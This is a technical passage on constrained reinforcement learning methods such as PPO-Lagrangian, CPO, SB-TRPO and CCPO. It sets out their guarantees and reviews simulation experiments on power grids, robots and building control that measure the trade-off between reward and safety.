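A full grid simulator has too many states for the linear program in the previous section, so researchers use a neural network as the policy and adjust its parameters a little at a time. Many methods for keeping such a policy within a limit build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017 for problems without a safety limit.

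PPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates each action's advantage, A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Because the estimates come from the old policy, they become unreliable if the new one behaves very differently. PPO therefore limits the gain from changing an action's probability. If ρ is the ratio of the new probability to the old, PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where "clip" keeps ρ within the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage from 10 per cent increases this average only until the probability reaches 12 per cent. PPO then repeats the process with new episodes.

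### Adding a Lagrange multiplier

PPO-Lagrangian, which OpenAI researchers introduced together with Safety Gym in 2019, learns the weight on safety cost alongside the policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and safety cost of every step.
2. Estimate the average safety cost per episode, C, and two advantages for each action, A_r for reward and A_c for safety cost.
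3. Improve the policy as in PPO, using A_r − λA_c as the advantage.
4. Change the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a small learning rate.

Suppose the limit d is 25, the batch has an average safety cost of 40, and η is 0.01. The multiplier then rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, say from 0.5 to 0.65. That can change whether an action becomes more or less likely. An action that earns 3 more reward than average and adds 5 more safety cost has a combined advantage of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 when the multiplier is 0.5, so it becomes more likely. When the multiplier is 0.65, the combined advantage is 3 − 3.25 = −0.25, so it becomes less likely. If the next batch has an average safety cost of 20, the multiplier falls by 0.05. The formula takes the maximum with 0 because a negative multiplier would reward the controller for violations.

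If step 3 found the best policy for each weight, these updates would be a standard way of solving the dual problem, and λ would settle near the shadow price. In practice, the policy moves only part of the way in each round, so proofs of convergence tend to assume that λ changes much more slowly than the policy. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, describe one such result for RCPO, an early method of this kind from 2018. RCPO converges to a locally optimal policy within the limit, but only under further assumptions, such as that every local optimum satisfies the limit. The result does not cover how often the controller breaks the limit before it converges.

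Published software can also depart from the formula in step 4. In Wagner and colleagues' experiments, the multiplier for PPO-Lagrangian starts at 0.001, and the Adam optimiser updates it with a learning rate of 0.035. Adam rescales each step by the size of recent ones, so the first increase is about 0.035 whether the policy exceeds its limit by 15 or by 150.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the safety cost is above the limit, even if the policy is improving quickly. It stops rising only when the safety cost reaches the limit, and by then the multiplier is too high.

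An invented example shows the effect. The shadow price is 0.5, and in each round the safety cost falls by 20 for every unit the multiplier is above 0.5 and rises at the same rate when it is below. The limit and the learning rate are 25 and 0.01 as before, and training starts with a safety cost of 40 and a multiplier of 0.5. After three rounds the safety cost is 24.9, just within the limit. Because the multiplier is still 0.84, well above 0.5, the safety cost keeps falling to about 10, and the controller gives up reward for safety that the limit does not require. The multiplier then sinks well below 0.5, and after 13 rounds the safety cost is back at 40. The average over the whole cycle is close to 25, so someone who saw only that figure would think training had succeeded.

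Engineers know this behaviour from thermostats and cruise controls, and their usual remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied it to the multiplier in 2020. The weight becomes

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I Σ(C − d) + K_D ΔC),

where the sum runs over all rounds so far and ΔC is the latest change in safety cost. The middle term alone is essentially the ordinary update. The first term responds to the present violation and disappears as soon as the violation does. The last raises the weight while safety cost is still climbing towards the limit. In the invented example, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.02 is enough to stop the safety cost at 19 on the way down, instead of 10, and the next peak is about 26 instead of 40.

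The PID remedy also works in simulated robots. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each controller exceeded a limit of 25 over the whole of training. They used eight tasks, and on the easiest version of each one where either method exceeded the limit, the PID version did so by less than PPO-Lagrangian. The two finished with similar results. The PID version has three gains to tune instead of one learning rate, and no theorem bounds how far it can still overshoot.

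### When the limit is zero

With d = 0, the update in step 4 becomes λ + ηC. Safety cost is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall. An average safety cost of 0.5 per episode adds 0.005 in each round and 5 over a thousand rounds. PID control helps less here, because its sum can't fall either. The oscillation it was designed to damp occurs only when the safety cost can drop below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

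In an exact calculation, too high a multiplier often does no harm. For the invented power line in the previous section, every multiplier above 5 gives the same policy, the best one with no safety cost. A learning controller, however, works from noisy estimates. With a multiplier of 50, an error of 0.1 in an action's estimated safety cost outweighs a reward difference of 4. An action that happens to look dangerous early in training becomes rare, so later batches contain little evidence that it is safe, and the multiplier on the original estimate never comes down. The controller can end up doing almost nothing. If the multiplier starts low instead, violations can continue for much of the training run before it is high enough to have much effect.

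Wagner and colleagues say that when the limit is zero, the results of multiplier methods depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. In their tests at this limit, PPO-Lagrangian often ended with low reward, frequent violations or both. But they used the software's default settings, so poor tuning may explain some of this.

### Limiting the size and direction of each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from 2017, builds the safety limit into each policy update. It extends trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. TRPO limits how far the policy can change in each round, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a typical bound of 0.01, the probabilities of two equally likely actions can shift to about 57 and 43 per cent. From the policies inside this trust region whose estimated safety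 cost is within the limit, CPO selects the one with the highest estimated reward. If none meets the limit, CPO makes a recovery step, which reduces safety cost as far as possible and ignores reward.

CPO therefore aims to respect the limit at every update. How closely it does so depends on estimates made with data from the old policy. Wagner and colleagues use a known bound on the error in these estimates, 4γA/(1 − γ)² times the largest KL divergence in any state, where A is the size of the largest advantage. With γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 396A. The guarantee holds during training, but at settings like these it is far too loose to rule out serious violations.

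Recovery steps can also trap the controller, as a two-step example from the same paper shows. The controller first decides whether to enter a second state, where it can earn a reward and must choose between a safe action and an unsafe one. The best policy enters and then acts safely. An untrained policy sometimes chooses the unsafe action, so entering has an expected safety cost. The limit on this cost is zero, but the trust region prevents any probability from reaching exactly zero, so the limit is never quite met and every CPO update is a recovery step. These steps never make entering more likely. If the initial probability of entering is a half, the reward never exceeds half of what is attainable.

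A looser limit can free the controller from this trap, but it can also lead to more violations. Wagner and colleagues reran four methods with a limit of 15 instead of 0 and measured "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. In a task where a simulated car earns reward by driving in circles inside a boundary, CPO's safe reward rose from about 1 to 8.3, while its share of violation-free episodes fell from 99 to 54 per cent. For a Lagrangian version of TRPO, both figures fell. In a task where a swimming robot must stay under a speed limit, all four methods broke that limit in at least 99 per cent of episodes. They conclude that on easier tasks such as these, looser limits reduced safety without substantially improving reward. This is true of the swimming task, but not of CPO on the driving task.

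FOCOPS (2020) solves almost the same problem as CPO in two stages. It first finds the best update as if the policy could assign any probability to any action, then fits the neural network to that answer. This requires only first derivatives, whereas CPO must also approximate the curvature of the KL divergence. The second stage adds error, since the network may be unable to match the ideal policy.

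### Penalties, switching and a safety allowance

P3O (2022) returns to a penalty but applies it only to the excess over the limit. It subtracts κ·max(0, C − d) instead of λC, and increases the weight κ during training up to a fixed ceiling. Starting the penalty at the limit solves a problem from the previous section, where no fixed weight on all safety cost could single out the invented power line's policy for a limit of 0.2. With κ = 6 on the excess alone, that policy scores 8, against 7 for always resting a hot line and 9 − 6 × 0.2 = 7.8 for always trimming it. The same policy scores highest with any κ above the shadow price of 5. If the ceiling on κ is below the shadow price, however, a policy that breaks the limit scores highest.

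CRPO (2021) doesn't use a multiplier. If the latest estimate of safety cost is within the limit, the next update improves reward. Otherwise, it reduces safety cost. Near the limit, the controller may swing between the two kinds of update. If the limit is zero, a few persistent violations are enough to make almost every update reduce safety cost. A later variant, PCRPO, averages the direction that improves reward and the direction that reduces safety cost. If the two are more than 90 degrees apart, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other.

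Sauté changes the task instead of the training method. It adds the remaining safety allowance to the state and, once the allowance falls below zero, replaces the normal reward with a fixed penalty at every step. Any standard learning method can then train the policy. As the penalty grows without bound, the solution approaches the best policy that stays within the limit in every episode, not just on average. With a finite penalty and imperfect training, the result can be very different. On most of the tasks used by Tomilin and colleagues, PPO with Sauté behaved much like PPO with no limit.

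| Method | What theory promises during training | What theory promises at the end | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, with or without PID | Nothing | For simpler relatives such as RCPO, a locally optimal policy within the limit | The multiplier changes slowly, and every local optimum meets the limit |
| CPO and FOCOPS | Each update exceeds the limit by no more than a known, often very large, error | At a limit of zero, CPO can miss the best reward | The policy starts within the limit, and estimates from the old policy are accurate |
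| P3O | Nothing | The highest-scoring policy is the best one within the limit | The penalty weight is above the shadow price, and training finds the highest score |
| CRPO | Nothing for any single update | Convergence towards the best attainable reward and the limit | Accurate estimates, and a finite model or a very wide network |
| Sauté | Nothing | Every episode stays within the limit | An unlimited penalty, and training that finds the best policy |

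Most of these guarantees apply to the end of training, and an algorithm can exceed the limit before then. Tomilin and colleagues tracked PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, P3O and FOCOPS in a task where a simulated humanoid must stay below a speed limit. All four met the safety limit by the end, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. Averaged over the whole run, P3O's safety cost was more than double the permitted amount.

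### Requiring only part of the possible safety gain

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) for limits of zero, to avoid both the rising multiplier and CPO's trap. In each round, the algorithm first finds the largest possible reduction in safety cost inside the trust region. The new policy must achieve at least a fixed fraction β of that reduction, and the algorithm picks the policy with the highest reward among those that do. Suppose the safety cost is 40 and the safest policy in the region would lower it to 36. With β = 0.75, the algorithm picks the highest-reward policy in the region with a safety cost of 37 or less.

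Setting β to 1 gives CPO again, including its recovery steps. With a lower β, the controller can use part of the permitted policy change for other purposes. In the example with the second state, it can make the unsafe action rarer instead of avoiding that state altogether. Once the unsafe action is rare enough, entering the state earns reward with little loss of safety.

Calculating this update exactly is difficult for a large network, so the practical version mixes two simpler steps, one aimed only at increasing reward and one aimed only at reducing safety cost. It gives the safety step the smallest share that meets the requirement. If the reward step would raise safety cost by 1 and the safety step would lower it by 4, the required reduction is 0.75 × 4 = 3. The safety step then needs a share of 80 per cent, because 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3. Finally, the algorithm checks the combined step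 on the collected data and shortens it if it changes the policy too much or raises the estimated safety cost.

The paper proves that, in a finite model where every update is exact, safety cost never rises from one round to the next and converges to the lowest attainable level. For any β below 1, reward also converges to the best attainable at that level. For the practical version, the paper proves that a short enough step reduces safety cost whenever the gradient of safety cost (the direction in which it rises fastest) isn't zero. Reward doesn't fall either if the safety step is no more than 90 degrees from the direction that improves reward. The proof for the practical version assumes exact gradients, which no controller has when it learns from a finite batch of episodes.

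Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten earlier methods on seven robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They set every earlier method's limit to zero and trained each method five times, for 20 million steps. Across the seven tasks, SB-TRPO completed between 66 and 100 per cent of episodes without a violation, and its safe reward was always positive. Its hardest task was driving a car to a goal among hazards, where it had 66 per cent violation-free episodes and a safe reward of 1.4. On the same task, CPO had 82 per cent and −0.73, and FOCOPS had 27 per cent and 1.6. The angles of the updates support the recovery-step explanation. On the circular driving task, CPO's updates were mostly at 90 degrees or more to the direction that improves reward, while SB-TRPO's were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees.

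The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its designers chose β after a small search on tasks of this kind and left the other methods at their default settings. According to the theorem, every β below 1 leads to the same final safety cost and reward, but in the experiments, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 steadily moved the trained policies from more reward to more safety. The training runs evidently ended well before the theorem's conclusion applies, so in practice β is another setting that trades safety against reward. SB-TRPO also can't take an arbitrary positive limit, so it isn't suited to tracing a whole trade-off curve. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the method is deployed.

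### Learning a warning signal and resolving conflicts

In several of these tasks, the safety cost is zero until the robot touches a hazard. A policy that passes a centimetre away gets the same safety cost as one that stays far away, so the algorithm has less to learn from as violations become rare. For this reason, SB-TRPO policies that had reached almost no safety cost sometimes began committing violations again.

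Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, replace the safety cost with a learned measure of future risk. Each state x has an unsafety score s(x), which is 0 if all constraints hold and approaches 1 as a violation gets worse. The risk F of a state then satisfies

F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x)) × (the expected risk of the next state).

If s could only be 0 or 1, the risk for a controller N steps from its first violation would be γᴺ. With γ = 0.99, the risk would be 0.37 at 100 steps before the violation and 0.90 at 10 steps, so the controller gets a warning well in advance. The risk in a state is zero only if the policy will never violate a constraint from that state. A second neural network learns F from the same episodes as the policy.

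The method, cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO), then calculates one direction that increases reward and another that reduces risk. If they are more than 90 degrees apart, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, as in PCRPO. For example, in a policy with two parameters, the reward direction might be (2, 0) and the risk direction (−1, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), increases reward but is at right angles to the risk direction, so to a first approximation it leaves risk unchanged. Removing the opposing parts gives (1, 1) and (0, 1). Every mixture of these with positive weights, such as (1, 2), improves both reward and risk. These mixtures form the cone in the method's name. CCPO chooses the weights so that both directions contribute equally, however large the original gradients were. If the two original directions are almost exactly opposite, it follows the risk direction.

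Hao and colleagues prove that every update of this projected kind increases reward and reduces risk, so their guarantee holds throughout training, not only at the end. It requires exact gradients, objectives whose gradients change smoothly, and steps below a fixed size. If the risk gradient also approaches zero only as risk nears its minimum, the policy comes close to the lowest attainable risk after a finite number of updates and stays there. It then reaches a point where no small change would improve reward without raising risk, though its reward may be well below the best attainable. The problem set-up also assumes that each action has a single definite result, which is not true of a power grid with random faults.

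The clearest test is a simulated car that has to brake before an obstacle, because the best solution is known. From 15 starting positions and speeds, CCPO always stopped the car in time and scored on average 1.05 per cent worse than the optimum. CPO also stopped it every time but scored 39 per cent worse, and PPO-Lagrangian and P3O each failed from at least one starting point. The problem has only two state variables and no noise, so it is close to the conditions the theorems assume.

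On four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three and came very close to the lowest on the fourth. The amount of reward it gave up varied by task. In steering a car to a goal, CCPO had a violation rate of 0.48 per cent and a reward of 28.6, against 6.56 per cent and 30.7 for the method with the highest reward. With a racing car, its violation rate was 4.5 per cent and its reward 13.9, against 26 per cent and 17.7 for CPO. Violation rates suit a method that minimises risk better than one that works to a positive limit, because a policy can meet such a limit and still violate a constraint in many episodes. CCPO has no adjustable limit, so an operator willing to accept a safety cost of 25 for more reward cannot request that directly. The two newer methods have not been compared with each other, and both sets of experiments used simulated vehicles and robots, not grids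 or industrial plants.

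## Simulation experiments that impose or tighten a limit

Experiments in large simulators measure the reward and safety of the policies that a learning algorithm finds. These policies may be well short of the best, so the experiments don't trace the trade-off curve directly. The simplest design is to train one controller with a limit and another without. Pan and colleagues did this in their transmission task, with limits on overloaded lines and on shortfalls in spare generating capacity.

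### A transmission grid with and without limits

The controller schedules the 54 generators of the 118-node test network through a day of 48 half-hour steps. The outputs it chooses are only preferences, which adjust the generators' prices in a linearised power-flow calculation. This calculation searches for the cheapest way to meet demand within the line limits, so the remaining overloads presumably occur when the generators in operation can't meet demand without overloading a line. The calculation also stops after 200 iterations, so it may sometimes miss a solution that exists.

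Demand follows British records, minus wind and solar output. Training used data from April to December 2025, and the main test used data from January to March 2026. Operating cost covers fuel, start-ups and keeping generators running. Two safety totals each have a limit of zero: the megawatts by which flows exceed line capacity, and the megawatts by which spare generating capacity falls short of a 5 per cent margin.

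Pan and colleagues trained PPO without limits and PPO-Lagrangian with both limits. They trained each five times, for 20 million steps (about 417,000 simulated days), and tested every resulting policy on 50 days. They also tested two fixed rules. The merit-order rule switches generators on, starting with the cheapest, until their capacity covers demand plus 5 per cent, and ignores line limits. The other keeps every generator on.

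| Controller | Operating cost per day | Half-hours with an overload | Half-hours short of reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limits | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| Merit order | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 0% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of half-hour steps. PPO overloaded the grid in about 17 half-hours a day, and PPO-Lagrangian in just under three. The sizes of the overloads differed even more. The average daily safety cost for overloads was 247.67 under PPO and 1.76 under PPO-Lagrangian. By the task's definition, that is about 14.5 megawatts per overloaded half-hour for PPO and 0.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. The limits reduced the number of overloaded half-hours by a factor of about six and the total size of the overloads by a factor of about 140.

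PPO also had some days that were much worse than its average. Pan and colleagues write that the worst tenth of its days had a safety cost more than ten times the average. This can't be true of the worst tenth as a whole, because a tenth of the days at ten times the average would already account for the entire total. Some individual days may have had a cost that high.

No controller met the zero limit on overloads, and it is unclear whether any policy could. Even with every generator on, lines were overloaded in 3.5 per cent of half-hours. Generators have minimum outputs, so keeping all of them on may force power onto a congested line. The limit on reserve is attainable, since both PPO-Lagrangian and the all-on rule met it.

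The training records show that reward and safety conflicted within a single algorithm. As PPO's operating cost fell over the 20 million steps, its rates of overloads and reserve shortfalls both rose.

### Lower line ratings and higher demand

Pan and colleagues also ran two stress tests without retraining the controllers. In one they cut all line ratings to 85 per cent of normal, and in the other they raised demand by 15 per cent.

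| Controller | Overloads, normal conditions | Overloads, ratings at 85% | Overloads, demand up 15% | Operating cost per day, demand up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limits | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% | £1.82 million |
| Merit order | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% | £3.31 million |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% | £3.78 million |
| All generators on | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | £4.68 million |

PPO-Lagrangian had no reserve shortfalls in either test and far fewer overloads than PPO. But with lower ratings its overload rate rose to 2.6 times the normal level, while PPO's rose to 1.4 times. This suggests that PPO-Lagrangian often kept lines only just within their original ratings. Training a policy to a limit doesn't reward it for leaving a margin below that limit, so a designer who expects lower ratings, for example in a heatwave, has to train with those ratings or with a stricter limit.

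The gap between PPO-Lagrangian and the all-on rule was narrower in the higher-demand test. PPO-Lagrangian had an overload rate of 8.9 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the all-on rule, and cost £0.9 million a day less to operate.

Neither test shows how the best attainable reward changes when ratings fall. With the lower ratings, every controller's operating cost stayed within £0.01 million of its normal level, so almost the whole effect was extra overloads. A controller trained on the weaker grid might choose different generators, causing fewer overloads at a higher operating cost.

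### Why £1.92 million is not a shadow price

On the simulated grid, PPO-Lagrangian's operating cost was £1.92 million a day higher than PPO's. This difference is not the shadow price of safety, because a shadow price is the slope of the trade-off curve at one limit, and there is no reason to think that either policy lies on the curve.

Let g be a policy's suboptimality gap at its own level of safety cost. If PPO has a safety cost of d₁ and PPO-Lagrangian a safety cost of d₂, the measured difference in reward is

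[R(d₁) − g₁] − [R(d₂) − g₂] = R(d₁) − R(d₂) + (g₂ − g₁).

Suppose PPO falls £0.1 million a day short of the best reward possible at its level, and PPO-Lagrangian falls £0.5 million short of the best possible at its own. The true loss of reward would then be £1.52 million, and the other £0.4 million would be due to PPO-Lagrangian learning less well than PPO. If PPO had the larger gap, the true loss would be more than £1.92 million.

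PPO-Lagrangian probably had the harder learning problem, but its settings also differed from PPO's. It trained for the same number of steps at a sixth of the learning rate, with a weaker incentive to explore, a different activation function in its neural network, and a different way of keeping actions within their range. Part of the £1.92 million may therefore come from these settings rather than the limits.

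The comparison with the merit-order rule also shows that a reasonable policy can be far from the best. PPO's operating cost was £1.31 million a day lower than the rule's, even though PPO had enough reserve in nearly 93 per cent of half-hours. Some of that saving came from overloading lines, but the rule ignores line limits too. The rule may choose generators wastefully, and an algorithm could save money by choosing them better, without taking more risk.

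Even if both policies were optimal, it would be unclear what to divide the £1.92 million by, because overloads and reserve shortfalls changed together and each has its own shadow price. The difference also isn't the loss from meeting a zero limit, because PPO-Lagrangian still violates the limit on overloads. Theory predicts that the last few violations are the most expensive to remove, so an average over such a wide range is a poor guide to the slope at either end.

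The four controllers roughly follow that pattern. Moving from PPO to merit order adds about £57,000 a day to operating cost for each percentage point of overloads removed. The figure rises to £94,000 from merit order to PPO-Lagrangian, and to £340,000 from PPO-Lagrangian to keeping every generator on. These figures describe an operator's choices among these four controllers, two learned policies and two rules of thumb, and a better policy at any of the four levels would change them.

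An operator could also alternate between controllers from day to day. Using PPO on 22 per cent of days and PPO-Lagrangian on the rest would give the same overload rate as merit order, at an average cost of £3.08 million a day. Merit order costs £2.89 million a day and has fewer reserve shortfalls. A reader who saw only the two learned policies would therefore have overestimated the operating cost at that level of safety.

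### When the controller with a limit does worse on both counts

Two other tasks from Pan and colleagues show that comparisons of learned policies can be very misleading. In one, the controller manages six flexible loads on a 33-node local network. It can cancel some demand or postpone it by up to two hours. The reward is the negative of the energy lost in the wires, and the safety cost is the number of nodes whose voltage is more than 6 per cent from normal.

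| Controller | Energy lost per day | Voltage violations per half-hour |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.94 MWh | 0.0003 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit of zero | 2.41 MWh | 0.017 |
| No control | 2.89 MWh | 0.207 |

PPO-Lagrangian lost 0.475 MWh more energy a day than PPO and had about 50 times as many violations. PPO's policy would satisfy any limit that PPO-Lagrangian's satisfies, so PPO-Lagrangian falls at least 0.475 MWh a day short of the best attainable reward at its own level of safety, apart from measurement error.

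Pan and colleagues' results suggest that energy losses and voltage mostly improve together in this task, although they describe the two as conflicting. PPO received no penalty for violations, yet it almost eliminated them while reducing losses by a third. Lower demand means smaller flows, which reduce both losses and the drop in voltage along the wires. Once violations are rare, PPO-Lagrangian has little to learn from, and Pan and colleagues say it settled on an overly cautious policy. The zero limit may have contributed, because it prevents the multiplier from falling.

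Something similar happened in a task where twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads are controlled together on a 141-node network. The version with a Lagrange multiplier wasted as much power as no control. In a stress test that narrowed the permitted voltage band from 6 to 4 per cent either side of normal, it had violations in 7.9 half-hours a day, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary version and 8.7 for no control. The ordinary version's reward included a penalty for voltage violations, but doubling it changed almost nothing because there were no violations to penalise under normal conditions.

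In both tasks, the version with a multiplier lost more energy and had more violations than the ordinary version. Dividing the extra energy lost by the number of violations avoided would therefore give a negative number. The slope of a trade-off curve is never negative, so this number would reflect a difference between the algorithms rather than the trade-off between energy and safety.

### Three limits for the same robots

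A more informative design keeps the algorithm and task fixed and changes only the limit. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian this way on their eight robot tasks, with limits of 15, 25 and 35 on the safety cost per episode. The robot might, for example, have to push a block among hazards, walk under a low ceiling, or move forward with some of its feet off the ground.

They report that PPO-Lagrangian adapted its safety cost to each of the three limits in every task, and that reward fell as the limit tightened. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it, as concavity predicts. Showing this takes at least three limits, because a straight line passes through any two points.

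The sweep used only PPO-Lagrangian, however, and the main comparison suggests that this algorithm often earns far less than the best attainable reward. For that comparison, Tomilin and colleagues ran eight methods on three difficulty levels of each task, always with a limit of 25. They counted how often each method had the highest reward among those that stayed within the limit.

| Method | Highest reward within the limit, out of 24 | Share of task versions within the limit |
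|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, no limit | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO with Sauté | 1 | 25% |

No method was best throughout. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at staying within the limit, but in 22 of the 24 cases another method that also met the limit earned more reward. When a study compares PPO with only one constrained method, as in the transmission task, the measured loss of reward could therefore be quite different with another method.

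The low-ceiling task gives an idea of how large the error could be. Tomilin and colleagues also tried a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores and reuses past experience. Both Lagrangian methods stayed within the limit of 25, but the SAC version earned a reward of 4,988, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,719. PPO-Lagrangian's suboptimality gap in this task is therefore at least about 2,270, or 45 per cent of the SAC version's reward.

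The same task shows that a weak algorithm can make a limit look irrelevant. Without a limit, PPO had a safety cost below 25, while SAC exceeded 25. PPO may have stayed safe only because it hadn't learned the faster, riskier way of moving, so its result doesn't show that the limit has no effect on the best policy.

Ordinary tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. In the block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping range ε, a setting unrelated to safety, from 0.3 to 0.1, which restricts how much each update changes the policy. The rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. Across most of the settings they tried, the safety cost of the two Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit while the reward varied widely. A controller can therefore meet its limit precisely and still earn less than half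 the attainable reward, and checking its safety cost won't reveal the problem.

### Preparing a building for power cuts

A designer can also keep the limit the same and use a stricter measure of risk. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied limits on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average safety cost of the worst episodes. They compared their method, optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the average over all episodes, and worst-case SAC (WCSAC), which limits CVaR. ORAC also limits CVaR, but during training it favours actions that might be better than currently estimated.

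ORAC was designed because a strict limit on risk can stop a controller from exploring. In a small maze, a short path to the goal crosses a square where a guard is sometimes present. Crossing that square has a safety cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it. A longer path always has a safety cost of 4, and the limit is 5. If the guard appears 15 per cent of the time, the short path averages 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which is within the limit if the limit applies to the average over all episodes. The worst 5 per cent of episodes on the short path all have a safety cost of 20, so applying the limit to the average of those episodes requires the long path.

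WCSAC learned to take the long path in 60 per cent of its training runs, and ORAC did so in 100 per cent. When the guard appeared 10 per cent of the time, the figures were 30 and 80 per cent. In the illustrated failure, WCSAC took neither path. A safe route to the goal existed in every case, so when WCSAC failed, the lost reward came from poor exploration, not from the limit. McCarthy and colleagues had added a small bonus at one corner of the long path after early controllers failed to explore that path enough.

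McCarthy and colleagues then tested the methods in CityLearn, a building simulator where power cuts happen at random. An episode lasts 720 hours, or one month. About 10 per cent of those hours fall within a power cut, when the building has only its solar panels and battery. The controller can prepare for a power cut by charging the battery. The reward is higher when the building draws less electricity from the grid. The safety cost measures departures from the desired temperature, and the limit of 720 corresponds to an average departure of one degree. WCSAC and ORAC had to keep the average safety cost of the worst 5 per cent of months within this limit. Each method was trained ten times, for 3 million steps.

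| Method | Reward | Average safety cost | Average of worst 5% | Unserved energy in power cuts | Temperature violations in power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The last two columns give the proportion of energy demand unmet during power cuts and the proportion of power-cut steps with a temperature violation. The paper's text describes both as proportions, but its table labels them as percentages. The methods rank in the same order either way.

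Both methods that limit CVaR, WCSAC and ORAC, met their limit, but their reward was more than twice as far below zero as SAC-Lagrangian's. As in the transmission task, this difference doesn't come only from the stricter measure. SAC-Lagrangian's average safety cost was 773, above its limit of 720, so its reward reflects a looser limit than the one in the experiment. WCSAC and ORAC ended about 20 below their limit, slightly safer than necessary. Both departures exaggerate how much reward is lost by using the stricter measure. ORAC's reward was 118 higher than WCSAC's while satisfying the same limit, so at least part of WCSAC's lost reward was avoidable.

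During power cuts, ORAC, which prepares for bad months, had the fewest temperature violations. But SAC-Lagrangian left the least energy demand unmet, although it took no special account of bad months. None of the methods had a limit on unmet demand. Controlling the temperature more tightly also takes more energy, which may explain why WCSAC and ORAC did no better on this measure.

The safety cost also covers the whole month, and the power supply is normal in nine tenths of those hours. A controller can reduce its monthly total by keeping rooms closer to the desired temperature during normal supply, without preparing for power cuts. A designer mainly worried about power cuts would do better to use a separate safety cost and limit for them.

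CityLearn provides only one level of risk aversion to compare with SAC-Lagrangian. McCarthy and colleagues varied the level in two robot tasks, with a limit of 10 on the average of either the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes. In the easier task, where the robot moves to a goal, ORAC's reward fell from 34.2 to 32.8 under the stricter measure. In the harder task, where the robot must press the right button among moving obstacles, it fell from 13.9 to 11.2. WCSAC lost 4.1 in the harder task, compared with ORAC's 2.7, so the apparent effect of the same change on reward again depended on the algorithm. Neither method quite met the limit in that task under the stricter measure.

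### Testing the predicted curve

Concavity is a theorem for limits on an expected total, so experiments can't refute it, but they can show how sharply the curve bends in a particular task and whether learned policies follow it.

Of these experiments, only the sweep by Tomilin and colleagues has the right design for that. Its limits are equally spaced, so concavity requires R(25) − R(15) to be at least as large as R(35) − R(25). PPO-Lagrangian's rewards satisfied this condition, but they would show the same pattern if the algorithm fell further short of the best attainable reward as the limit tightened. Suppose the best attainable rewards at limits of 15, 25 and 35 were 80, 90 and 100, and PPO-Lagrangian fell short of them by 12, 4 and 2. The measured rewards would be 68, 86 and 98. Tightening the limit from 25 would appear to lose 18 and loosening it to gain 12, although either change would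 alter the best attainable reward by 10.

Random variation between training runs also makes the bend hard to measure. The bend is R(15) − 2R(25) + R(35), so errors in all three averages contribute to it. If each average has an independent error of 5 points, the error in the bend is about √6 × 5, or 12 points. Even with ten runs, the confidence intervals in the main comparison extended about 30 per cent either side of the average on the hardest robot tasks and about 5 per cent on the easiest. A bend would have to be very large to show up clearly on the hardest tasks.

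The other experiments vary something else. The transmission grid results for PPO and PPO-Lagrangian are two points from algorithms with different settings. The tests with lower line ratings change a physical threshold but not the policy. Shrinking the share of episodes that a CVaR limit covers can't raise the best attainable reward, but the theorem doesn't imply that the losses must grow.

A better test would train controllers for at least five limits, including one loose enough to have no effect, and plot reward against the safety cost each controller actually reached. Plotting against the requested limit would mix the shape of the curve with the algorithm's errors in meeting that limit. The test should also include several well-tuned algorithms and keep the best result at each level of safety. Each policy's reward is a lower bound on the best attainable reward at its safety cost, and mixing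 two policies gives a lower bound for the levels between them. The upper edge of these points is therefore the best available lower bound on the curve. Finding better policies can only raise it, and without an upper bound nobody can tell how far below the true curve it is.

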